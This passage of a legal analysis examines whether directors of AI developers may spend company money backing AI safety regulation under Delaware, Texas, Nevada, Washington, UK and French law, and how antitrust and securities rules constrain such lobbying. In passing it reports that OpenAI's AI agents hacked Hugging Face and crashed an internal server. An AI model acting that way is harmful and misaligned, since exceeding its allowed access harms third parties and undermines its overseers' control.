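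A stockholder could challenge the rule itself, because Section 365 of the statute requires PBC directors to balance three sets of interests and does not mention charters that tell them to ignore one. OpenAI could answer that the section already lets directors decide that one interest outweighs the others, and that its charter makes that choice in advance for one class of decisions. In the Meta case, Vice Chancellor Laster suggested that founders could write a different investor focus into a charter, which also supports OpenAI's position. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on the question, and the attorneys general's approval does not settle it.

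Even if the rule is valid, it does not oblige directors to support regulation. A director may oppose a licensing bill because she honestly thinks it would concentrate AI in too few hands or delay important medical research. She could also argue that the mission needs OpenAI to stay ahead, and that a costly law would slow it down. That argument is easy to abuse, because almost any commercial interest can be presented as a benefit to humanity. It is also less convincing because the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it, and the OpenAI Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead.

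OpenAI's agreement with California preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Critics say that OpenAI has removed safety from the mission. Fortune reported that OpenAI had changed the mission statement on the nonprofit's tax forms six times in nine filings, and that the latest version did not mention safety. The agreement does not preserve the tax-form statement, so its wording matters less to the mission-only rule than it might seem.

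### Is a safety bill a "safety and security issue"?

One argument for applying the rule to a safety bill is its broad wording. The rule covers "issues", whereas the memorandum describes the Safety and Security Committee's job more narrowly, as overseeing "processes and practices" for developing and releasing models. If the drafters had wanted the rule to have the same scope, they could have used the same words. The word "including" before the committee's decisions also suggests that those decisions are only examples of what the rule covers. A licensing law would determine which tests OpenAI must run and whether it may release a model, which are central safety questions for the company.

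OpenAI's policy work supports this reading. Its June 2026 policy agenda lists "Frontier model safety, security, and accountability" under safety (OpenAI, 2026). After its models hacked Hugging Face, the company urged California to strengthen SB 53. It would be awkward for OpenAI to present a bill to legislators as a response to its own safety failure and then tell a court that its position on the bill was not a safety issue.

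But the issues must be "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which could mean OpenAI's own models and security, not industry-wide rules. The only decisions the rule specifically mentions are those of a committee that reviews how the company builds and releases models, and a court might read the general phrase in light of that example. A broad reading could also cover so many bills that ordinary PBC balancing would hardly apply to OpenAI's political work.

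Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule "does not explicitly extend" to other decisions in which profit may conflict with the mission, "such as lobbying". This is some evidence against the broad reading, because the group wanted the rule to be as broad as possible. But it was discussing lobbying in general, including lobbying over taxes, copyright and data centers. The rule could exclude most lobbying and still cover lobbying on a bill about safety testing. Delaware's announcement describes the issues as relating to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology", which would support the broad reading. However, those words do not appear in the formal statement that Not For Private Gain quotes, so they probably matter little.

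The broad reading seems somewhat better for a bill like Northlake's, because the bill would directly control the company's testing and releases. The reading is much weaker for a bill on a subject such as AI and employment. A federal bill that both required safety audits and canceled state privacy laws would be a harder case, and directors might have to treat its parts differently.

The table assumes that Northlake is a PBC with OpenAI's mission-only rule and considers the licensing bill.

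| What the board does | If the bill is a safety and security issue | If it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backs the bill without considering the $635 million loss | Lawful | A failure to balance, but damages are unlikely |
| Backs the bill after weighing the loss | Breaks the mission-only rule, though the result may be the same | Lawful |
| Opposes the bill because it honestly thinks the law would harm humanity | Lawful if it considers nothing else | Lawful if it also weighs stockholders' interests |
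| Opposes the bill to save stockholders $12.3 billion | Breaks the mission-only rule | Lawful if it weighs the saving against the public's interests |

Directors must ignore the loss on one reading and weigh it on the other. If they are unsure which reading is right, wrongly ignoring the loss is probably less risky than wrongly weighing it. PBC directors without a conflict of interest are unlikely to owe damages for poor balancing. But the mission-only rule is an express command in the charter, and directors who knowingly disobeyed it would find it harder to claim good faith. Directors who are unsure could also get a lawyer's opinion before deciding.

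The rule also binds only the PBC's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain had called for a duty that covered officers too. Policy staff and executives decide many of a company's positions on bills, and the rule does not clearly cover decisions that never come before the board. A $20 million campaign would probably go to the board, but a letter to a legislator might not.

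OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing its own interpretation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the company had not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers, and asked it to do so in its first annual report on the mission. That report was due around the end of October and had not yet been released. No published explanation is known to have followed. OpenAI could also provide one in a share prospectus, since investors will want to know when directors must ignore their interests. The company filed for a public offering in June, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the filing was confidential. OpenAI will have to make a prospectus public before it sells shares.

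### Who could enforce the rule

The nonprofit has the most direct power. It can remove PBC directors who put profit ahead of safety, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, and that it had caused other delays by requesting more information. His testimony is evidence that the committee uses its authority over models, but there is no similar public evidence that it has reviewed a position on legislation.

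The main weakness is that the nonprofit's directors would mostly be judging themselves. As of October 2026, nine of its 11 directors also sat on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. If the PBC's board opposed a safety bill for financial reasons, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine directors to join them in a majority vote to remove anyone. The agreement requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, but the PBC's compliance chief helps provide it.

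The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's success. If a nonprofit owned 26 percent of Northlake, the campaign would cost it about $165 million on average. The mission-only rule excludes that loss too, because the nonprofit is a stockholder. But directors might argue that the good the nonprofit could do with the money is part of the mission. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant makes this problem worse by rewarding rapid growth even when the public would benefit from caution.

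Other stockholders can push directors in the opposite direction. Stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If all shares have equal votes and the nonprofit opposes removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would also appoint the replacements. Investors would therefore struggle to take control this way, but the possibility of removal might still make a director cautious about supporting an expensive law.

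The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's directors and could go to court if those directors let the PBC sacrifice the mission for money. California can also enforce its memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court. That agreement is with the nonprofit, though, and its clause on the mission-only rule is about what the PBC's charter contains. California would have a clear complaint if OpenAI deleted the rule, but if the rule stayed and PBC directors ignored it in one lobbying decision, the state might have to argue that the nonprofit had failed to supervise them.

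It would also need evidence of what the directors considered. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier, and it resumed testing three days after its AI agents crashed an internal server. These facts suggest poor safety management, but they do not show that any director weighed profits. California has begun investigating the hack. Board minutes about a safety bill could be much more revealing, if the directors discussed one.

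Stockholders might enforce the rule through a derivative suit claiming that directors had disobeyed the charter. The statute sets a minimum stake for suits about PBC balancing, and a court would have to decide whether that minimum also applies to a rule that forbids balancing. The nonprofit would easily meet the minimum, but its board overlaps with the one it would be suing. Most other investors would have little reason to sue directors for paying too much attention to investors' returns. An investor who cared about safety could try, though she would face the usual obstacles to such a suit. Members of the public have no clear right to bring a derivative suit.

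### What Musk's lawsuit left open

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's original promise. He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit business and remove Altman. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue, which ended the case. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in Fortune that the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself.

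The verdict was based on timing, so it did not establish whether OpenAI had broken its promise or what its directors owe the mission. Gadinis thinks the trial became a contest over which billionaire should control AI, when the law should focus on how companies make safety decisions. He proposes a "social business judgment standard", under which courts would examine whether a company had set its safety policies through a careful process with expert advice and clear reasons. That standard could help expose a board that never seriously considered a safety bill, but judges have not adopted it.

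The mission-only rule did not exist when Musk sued, so his case was unlikely to settle what the rule covers. The verdict also did not decide whether the attorneys general could bring their own case, and California expressly reserved its rights in the memorandum. A dispute over the rule would concern what directors have done since October 2025, rather than the promises OpenAI made to its founders a decade earlier.

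## Directors' duties outside Delaware

Outside Delaware, none of the corporate laws that govern leading AI companies stops a board from supporting a costly safety law that it expects to help the company. These laws differ mainly in how they treat Northlake's candid board, which recorded that stockholders would be worse off and that this did not matter. Texas and Nevada appear to protect those directors better than Delaware does, while British law is about as strict as Delaware's.

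### Permission and obligation

More than thirty American states have stakeholder statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as stockholders. Many date from the takeover battles of the 1980s, when legislators wanted boards to be free to refuse a high bid from a buyer who planned to close local factories. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary corporations.

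Almost all of these statutes give directors permission but impose no obligation. A director can cite one in her defense, but an employee cannot use it to make her consider employees' interests. Texas has a rule of each kind. Under the section in FindLaw's *Management by Board of Directors* (2024), directors of an ordinary Texas corporation are "entitled to consider" the company's long-term interests, and nothing in that section stops them from taking an action that promotes a social, charitable or environmental purpose. The board of a Texas PBC, by contrast, "shall" balance the same three sets of interests as a Delaware PBC's board, according to Counsel Stack's *Duties of Directors* (2026).

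If Northlake were an ordinary Texas corporation, its board could choose whether to consider the people an AI accident might hurt. If it were a public benefit corporation, its board would have to consider them, but in neither case would the board have to support the licensing bill.

### Washington and Microsoft

Washington, where Microsoft is incorporated, has no general stakeholder statute. State law requires directors to act in good faith, with ordinary care, and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the corporation's best interests. Since 2012 Washington has let companies become "social purpose corporations", whose directors may give weight to a stated social purpose, but Microsoft is not one.

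In practice, Washington law produces results close to Delaware's, as the Starbucks case showed. In 2009 the Washington Supreme Court also adopted Delaware's approach to the demand rule. Washington's exculpation statute is slightly more generous to directors. It lets a charter eliminate their liability for damages except for intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful distributions and improper personal benefits, with no separate exception for bad faith. The candid board could argue that it made an honest mistake about its duties, though a stockholder would reply that it deliberately put the company second.

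The suggestion that Microsoft's directors might breach their duty by spending on OpenAI's models is weak, because the law allows an informed board to take the risk that OpenAI will withhold a model.

### Nevada and xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI began as a Nevada corporation in March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. At first it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The Decoder reported that this status committed xAI to the interests of employees and others it dealt with, and required an annual outside assessment and a public report on its impact. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it.

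xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX then took over the combined business in February 2026, in a deal that valued the whole group at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). At first xAI remained a separate subsidiary, according to a Reuters report that Gondola summarized. In May, however, Musk confirmed that it would cease to exist as a standalone company, as *Following the merger* recounts. A decision to back a safety bill would now belong to SpaceX's board, under Texas law.

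Nevada law still matters because other companies could choose it and because it is a likely model for Texas. Nevada directors may consider employees, customers, the economy, the community and society, and need not treat the effect on any one group as the dominant factor. To win damages, a stockholder must overcome a presumption that the directors acted in good faith, then prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that gross negligence is not enough and that the director must have known that the conduct was wrongful.

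The candid directors would probably pass that test. They knew stockholders would lose, but they could cite the statute as their reason for thinking they were allowed to consider the public.

### Texas after Senate Bill 29

Texas rewrote much of its corporate law in May 2025 to compete with Delaware for companies. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), Senate Bill 29 (SB 29) put the business judgment rule into statute for every listed Texas company and for other companies that opt in. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, were informed, sought to further the corporation's interests and obeyed the law. A stockholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

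SB 29 protects directors more broadly than an exculpation clause in Delaware, which removes only damages. Without this proof, neither the company nor its stockholders have any "cause of action" against a director, which seems to rule out an injunction against the directors as well. Northlake's hurried board, which approved the $20 million in a five-minute call, would face little risk. The candid board's minutes might rebut the presumption that it was furthering the corporation's interests, but the stockholder would still have to show something like intentional misconduct. Directors could answer that Texas does not prohibit actions with a social purpose. This defense is good but not certain to succeed, because the permission is limited to what "this section" prohibits, and a judge might find a stricter duty in older Texas cases.

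SB 29 also lets a listed company require anyone bringing a derivative suit to own a minimum stake of up to 3 percent of its shares. At Northlake, 3 percent would be worth $15 billion. SpaceX adopted the maximum, which was about 392 million shares based on the share counts in its *S-1/A*, filed before its June 2026 public offering. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* valued that stake at roughly $53 billion. Fortune (2026) concluded that only Musk was likely to own enough to sue. SpaceX's bylaw lets stockholders combine their shares, so a group of large funds could qualify, but funds of that size rarely bring such suits.

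A federal judge has already enforced a threshold like this. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares, sued its directors for ending the airline's free-baggage policy. Southwest had adopted a 3 percent threshold after he made his demand but before he sued. Judge Kinkeade dismissed the case in March 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). The firm predicts that later constitutional challenges will be even harder, but it had filed a brief supporting the threshold, and the Texas Supreme Court may still disagree.

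The threshold protects a board whether it supports or opposes the licensing bill. An investor with $1 billion of Northlake stock could not sue over the board's support for the bill or over its spending the same money to defeat it.

House Bill 988, which a Texas legislator filed in November 2024, would have held directors to a much stricter rule, making it a breach of duty to put any other consideration above maximizing the value of the company's shares. Open States' *HB 988* (2025) lists a referral to committee in March 2025 and no vote. A failed bill is poor evidence of what existing law means, but HB 988 is close to what people often assume corporate law already requires. Even under the bill, a board could have backed the licensing law if it honestly expected that law to raise the share price in the long run.

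### The United Kingdom's section 172

British law obliges directors to think about other people but keeps stockholders' benefit as the goal. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way she considers, in good faith, would be most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. "Members" is the British term for stockholders. In doing so she must have regard to a list of factors:

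- the likely long-term consequences of the decision
- employees' interests
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of business conduct
- fairness between members

The list is not exhaustive, and directors decide how much weight to give each factor. A company whose constitution gives it purposes other than its members' benefit can pursue those purposes instead.

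The candid board would therefore probably be in breach because, although it had regard to the community, it did not believe that the campaign would benefit the members. The prepared board, which expected the licensing law to help Northlake, would not be in breach even if it was wrong, because the test concerns what the directors honestly believed.

### ClientEarth v. Shell

In the leading British case on this kind of dispute, an investor wanted a company to do more for the public. ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, sued the oil company's 11 directors in 2023. It argued that their plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 was unreasonable and would hurt Shell financially, and that they had failed to prepare to comply with a Dutch court's order that Shell cut its emissions 45 percent by 2030. ClientEarth asked for a declaration that the directors had breached their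 duties and an order that they adopt a proper climate strategy.

In England a stockholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative suit. At the first stage, the judge must dismiss the application if the stockholder's own evidence does not make out a prima facie case. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023) refused permission at that stage.

ClientEarth's main witness was one of its own lawyers, who acknowledged that he had no expertise in climate science or economics. Without expert evidence, the charity could not show that the directors' plan was outside the range of reasonable decisions. It also did not explain how the directors had gone wrong in balancing climate risk against a large business's other concerns. The order it wanted was too vague for a court to supervise. Shell's shareholders had backed the climate strategy with 88.4 percent of the votes in 2021 and 80 percent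 in 2022, while the investors who wrote in support of the lawsuit held about 0.17 percent of the shares.

Trower also inferred from the 27 shares that ClientEarth's real aim was to advance its own policy agenda. He accepted that it sincerely believed the suit would help Shell. But if it would not have sued without that policy aim, it was not acting in good faith, which the permission rules require. ClientEarth asked for permission to appeal, as Mondaq reported, and the Court of Appeal refused in November 2023.

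An AI safety group that bought a few Northlake shares and sued the board for opposing the licensing bill would face all these problems. It would need experts to testify that no reasonable board could oppose the bill, and its campaigning would count against it.

A hedge fund that owned 2 percent of Northlake and sued over the board's *support* for the bill would give a judge less reason to suspect an ulterior motive, and it could ask the directors to repay a definite sum, the $20 million. But it would still have to show that they did not honestly believe the campaign would help the company, or that no reasonable board could have thought so. Trower wrote that an honest but unreasonable belief does not breach section 172, although it might breach the separate duty of care. The fund would struggle against the prepared board and would have a much better case against the candid one. Even then,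 the court would have to refuse permission if Northlake's stockholders validly voted to ratify the decision.

Trower also held that directors owe their company no separate duty to make it obey a foreign court's order. They must respond to the order in line with their ordinary English duties, which include having regard to the company's reputation. If a British developer disobeyed a California court's order to stop releasing a model, it would face the penalties, but its directors would not automatically have breached their duties to it.

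### Google DeepMind and its parent

Section 172 applies to the directors of Google DeepMind's London operating company, but its effect differs because the company's only member is another company in the Alphabet group. If that parent wants its subsidiary to support a licensing law, the subsidiary's directors can reasonably conclude that doing so benefits the members as a whole. They must still use independent judgment, and they must protect creditors if the subsidiary is heading for insolvency.

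The parent is the only member entitled to bring the ordinary derivative claim, and it can replace the directors instead. An outside Alphabet stockholder would have to try a "double derivative" claim, in which an investor in the parent sues on behalf of the subsidiary. Trower noted that older judge-made rules govern such claims in England and also require a prima facie case.

Delaware law treats subsidiaries similarly. In *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and its stockholders. Google DeepMind's British directors therefore have little independent say over Alphabet's politics. Alphabet's board can decide whether to spend $20 million on a safety bill, and Delaware law governs that decision. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal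 structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

### France and Mistral

France goes further than Britain in separating a company's interest from that of its stockholders. Since 2019, article 1833 of the French Civil Code has required managers to run every company in its corporate interest and to consider the social and environmental effects of its activity. French lawyers disagree about how far the corporate interest differs from the stockholders' common interest, but it can include the company's survival and its relations with employees and others.

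French law requires managers to consider the social and environmental issues raised by the company's business, but it doesn't require any particular result. A company decision is not void merely because managers ignored those issues. Someone seeking damages would have to prove fault, and that the fault caused them a loss. Any shareholder, however small their holding, can sue managers on the company's behalf without first getting a court's permission, which makes France more open to such suits than Britain or Texas.

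Mistral, the Paris-based AI developer, has a duty to consider social stakes, yet in July 2025 it joined dozens of European companies in asking the European Union to delay key parts of its AI Act by two years. The duty leaves Mistral free to argue that rushed rules would themselves harm European society.

A French company can also become a *société à mission*, or mission company. It writes a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives into its articles. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors its progress, and an independent body checks the results. If the company falls short, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to bar it from using the label. Mistral is not known to have adopted this status.

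Mission company status does not protect managers from investors. The food company Danone adopted it in 2020 with 99 percent of the shareholder vote. Less than a year later, after activist investors complained about the company's returns, the board removed the chief executive who had championed the change.

### Northlake under five laws

Under each of these laws, Northlake's prepared board could spend the $20 million supporting the licensing bill, and a board that honestly thought the bill would hurt the company could spend the money opposing it. The table covers the candid board, assuming Northlake is an ordinary listed company in each place.

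| Law | Other people's interests | Who can sue for the company | The candid board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | No general stakeholder statute | A stockholder, subject to the demand rule | Some risk, perhaps less than in Delaware |
| Texas | Directors may promote a social purpose | Holders of 3 percent ($15 billion), if Northlake adopts the maximum threshold | Probably safe |
| Nevada | Directors may consider them | A stockholder, subject to the demand rule | Probably safe from damages |
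| United Kingdom | Directors must have regard to them, for the members' benefit | Any member, with the court's permission | Probably a breach, but stockholders can ratify it |
| France | Managers must consider social and environmental stakes | Any stockholder | Uncertain, and depends on whether the campaign serves the corporate interest |

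## Limits that come from other bodies of law

A board can meet its duties to stockholders and still break the law in the way it supports a safety bill. Antitrust, securities, election and charity law all limit what AI companies may do in politics, whether they support a bill or oppose it. These rules mainly protect customers, investors, voters and the tax system, so becoming a public benefit corporation does not loosen them.

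These limits don't ban companies from supporting regulation, though people can easily mistake them for a ban. Northlake needs no antitrust waiver to campaign for the licensing bill, even alongside its rivals. Antitrust is the most likely source of confusion, because Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that AI companies would need a waiver before holding certain safety talks.

### Asking for a law together

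Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's benefits for competition with its harms. A pact among AI developers to delay new models could count as a restriction of output.

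Competitors may nevertheless ask a government to impose the same delay on all of them. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects such requests. In the first case, railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through groups that looked independent, and had helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not cover joint efforts to influence lawmaking, even if their purpose was to hurt competitors. In 1965 it applied the same rule to a miners' union and large coal companies accused of lobbying for a higher minimum wage in order to drive small mines out of business.

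Northlake and its three largest rivals could therefore pool their money, draft the licensing bill together and lobby for it. They would be protected even if they privately hoped that the cost of a license would keep startups out of the market.

The doctrine has an exception for shams, in which a company uses a government procedure to harm competitors and does not care about the result. If Northlake filed baseless objections to every startup's license application just to delay the startups, they could sue. A sincere campaign for the bill is not a sham, even if the motive is selfish.

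The doctrine also does not protect everything that competitors do to get a law passed. In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city gave in. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott was illegal, although its purpose was to obtain legislation. AI companies that agreed to release no models until Congress passed a licensing law would have the same problem.

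Companies need to take similar care when they work through private standards bodies. In a 1988 case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. If Northlake and its rivals write safety tests through an industry body, they should not be able to use the vote to exclude a competitor's safe product.

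The table applies these rules to Northlake. Its last four rows follow Felstead's analysis of several ways developers might pause work on dangerous models.

| What happens | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Northlake and its rivals jointly lobby for the licensing bill | Protected, unless the campaign is a sham |
| Northlake delays a model on its own, with no understanding with rivals | Little |
| Developers sign separate contracts with one auditor and pause if any of their models fails its tests | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
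| Developers agree among themselves to pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Developers pause because a law requires it | No violation |

OpenAI's public Charter may raise an antitrust question. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to help it instead. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to agree to accept its help. That arrangement might be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

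### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing their progress. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated the discussions or at least enabled them, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favorably that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin.

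Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Altman made his remark about the exemption two days after the essay. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in federal court in Northern California, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and three times the subscribers' losses in damages. No ruling on their claims is known as of early December 2026.

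The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they intended to go ahead anyway. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

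The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. Rivals can say publicly that slower progress would be safer without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not establish a conspiracy. Lehane's remark is more useful to them because it refers to joint work. But comparing methods for testing models is very different from agreeing on when to release them. The plaintiffs must also show that they received less for their money than they otherwise would have.

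They accept most of what Northlake wants to do. According to Fortune, they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or asking for an antitrust exemption. Huamani adds that they do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety. They object to rivals imposing a slowdown by private agreement.

That kind of agreement could cost Northlake far more than its campaign. Suppose Northlake and its rivals have 50 million paying subscribers and illegally agree to delay their new models by six months. If the delay makes each subscription worth $2 less a month, subscribers lose $600 million, and treble damages come to $1.8 billion. A court could generally hold any one member of the conspiracy responsible for the whole amount. Directors who knew the agreement was illegal would also have breached their duty of loyalty under Delaware law.

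A board can stay within antitrust law by keeping joint lobbying separate from business plans. Northlake's representatives can discuss the bill's text with rivals and plan advertisements supporting it, preferably with a written agenda and a lawyer present. They should not exchange release dates, prices or training schedules, or promise to follow the bill's restrictions before it becomes law.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

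Companies that want to cooperate without a new law have little official guidance. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors near the end of the previous administration and did not replace them, as the free-market research group CEI complained. On February 23, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department announced an inquiry into new guidance, according to comments by the technology trade association NetChoice (2026).

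Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed the effort as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether companies that request safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time are sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

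Other officials and lawyers have been less hostile to cooperation. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, or that the agencies could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

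The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views in November. They mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department issue business review letters, which tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another noted that judges may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would make buildings unsafe.

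The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not report how many held each view, so the exercise is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Guidance also offers limited protection to companies facing *Buist*, because a business review letter tells them what the Justice Department intends to do but does not stop customers from suing. Only Congress could reliably protect them from such suits.

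One of the experts preferred regulating AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. That approach would also avoid the antitrust problem, since companies are allowed to all slow down if the law requires it. A company that wants an industry-wide slowdown therefore has a good reason to support binding regulation. Anthropic needed no antitrust waiver when, as Amodei recounts, it helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

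### What a listed company tells investors

Once Northlake's board has approved the campaign, securities law limits what the company may tell investors about it. Federal law generally lets companies take unpopular political positions, but it forbids them to mislead investors about facts that matter to the value of their shares. An investor who bought at a price inflated by a misleading statement can sue the company herself without first asking the board to sue. The business judgment rule and the Delaware exculpation clause do not protect the company from that claim.

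*Craig v. Target* shows the difference. In May 2023, customers boycotted Target over its Pride month merchandise, and the retailer's sales and share price fell. Brian Craig, a stockholder, sued in Florida with the help of America First Legal, a conservative legal group. He alleged that Target had told investors its board was monitoring social and political risks, when the board was watching only for criticism that the company was doing too little for diversity and other social causes. He also alleged that Target's general warnings had hidden the risk of a backlash from customers who opposed such efforts.

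In December 2024 Judge John Badalamenti refused to dismiss Craig's case against Target. Target could lawfully sell the merchandise, but Craig had plausibly alleged that it misled investors about the risk. Badalamenti ruled only on whether the allegations were adequate, and no verdict against Target is known to have followed. Kenneth Simeone had failed to get Disney's emails partly because he was challenging a political decision that belonged to the board. Craig got further by challenging what Target had told its investors.

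Companies are most exposed to investor lawsuits when they describe an existing problem as a possibility. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could damage its business, but allegedly did not say that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

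Suppose an official tells Northlake that the government will cancel a $300 million contract because of the licensing campaign. If Northlake's next annual report says only that its political positions "could" affect government business, the report may mislead investors. If the share price then falls 1 percent when the truth comes out, the company loses $5 billion in market value. Only investors who bought while the price was inflated could recover, and they would have to show that the revelation caused the drop. Their claims could still be much larger than the campaign's $20 million cost.

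Northlake does not have to announce its opinion of every bill. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main federal rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. Separate disclosure rules require a listed company to discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. The estimate is $2 billion a year and the bill has a real chance of passing, so Northlake should get advice on whether to include the law in that discussion.

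A company making an initial public offering must be especially careful about what it says. Investors who can trace their shares to the offering may sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. The statute that usually protects forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings does not cover initial public offerings.

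Anthropic's blunt prospectus warnings about its policy positions therefore help the company as well as investors. The warnings would help much less if Anthropic already knew of specific retaliation and had not disclosed it.

Securities law also limits publicity that could stir up demand for shares before an offering. Days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the limits, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by emphasizing how dangerous they are, so its lawyers presumably had to review even a call to slow down its own business with care.

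To stay within these rules, Northlake's board should make sure the people who write its investor reports see the lobbying estimates and do not contradict them.

### How the campaign money may be spent

Lobbying and election rules determine how Northlake can use the $20 million. Suppose the licensing bill is before Congress and the board splits the budget between lobbyists and public advertising.

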